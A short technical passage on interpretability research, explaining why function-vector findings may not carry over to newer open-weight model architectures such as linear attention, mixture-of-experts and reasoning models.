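Newer designs are a bigger gap. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026), a paper on AI search agents, describes three current open-weight families: Qwen3.5 and 3.6, DeepSeek-V4, and OpenAI's gpt-oss. None of the function-vector studies cited here covers them, and each has a feature that could affect the results:

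- Qwen3.5 and 3.6 use linear attention in part of the network. Such layers keep a running summary of earlier tokens instead of looking each one up, so information about the demonstrations may reach the last token by a different route.
- DeepSeek-V4 and the Qwen models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks. Adding a vector to the hidden state could change which networks the router picks.
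- The gpt-oss models reason in writing before they answer. A vector would have to affect the answer through that text, unless the experimenter made the model answer at once.

Copying a hidden state would still be possible in all of them, so the basic transplant needs no new method. However, outside researchers can't copy hidden states in proprietary models.
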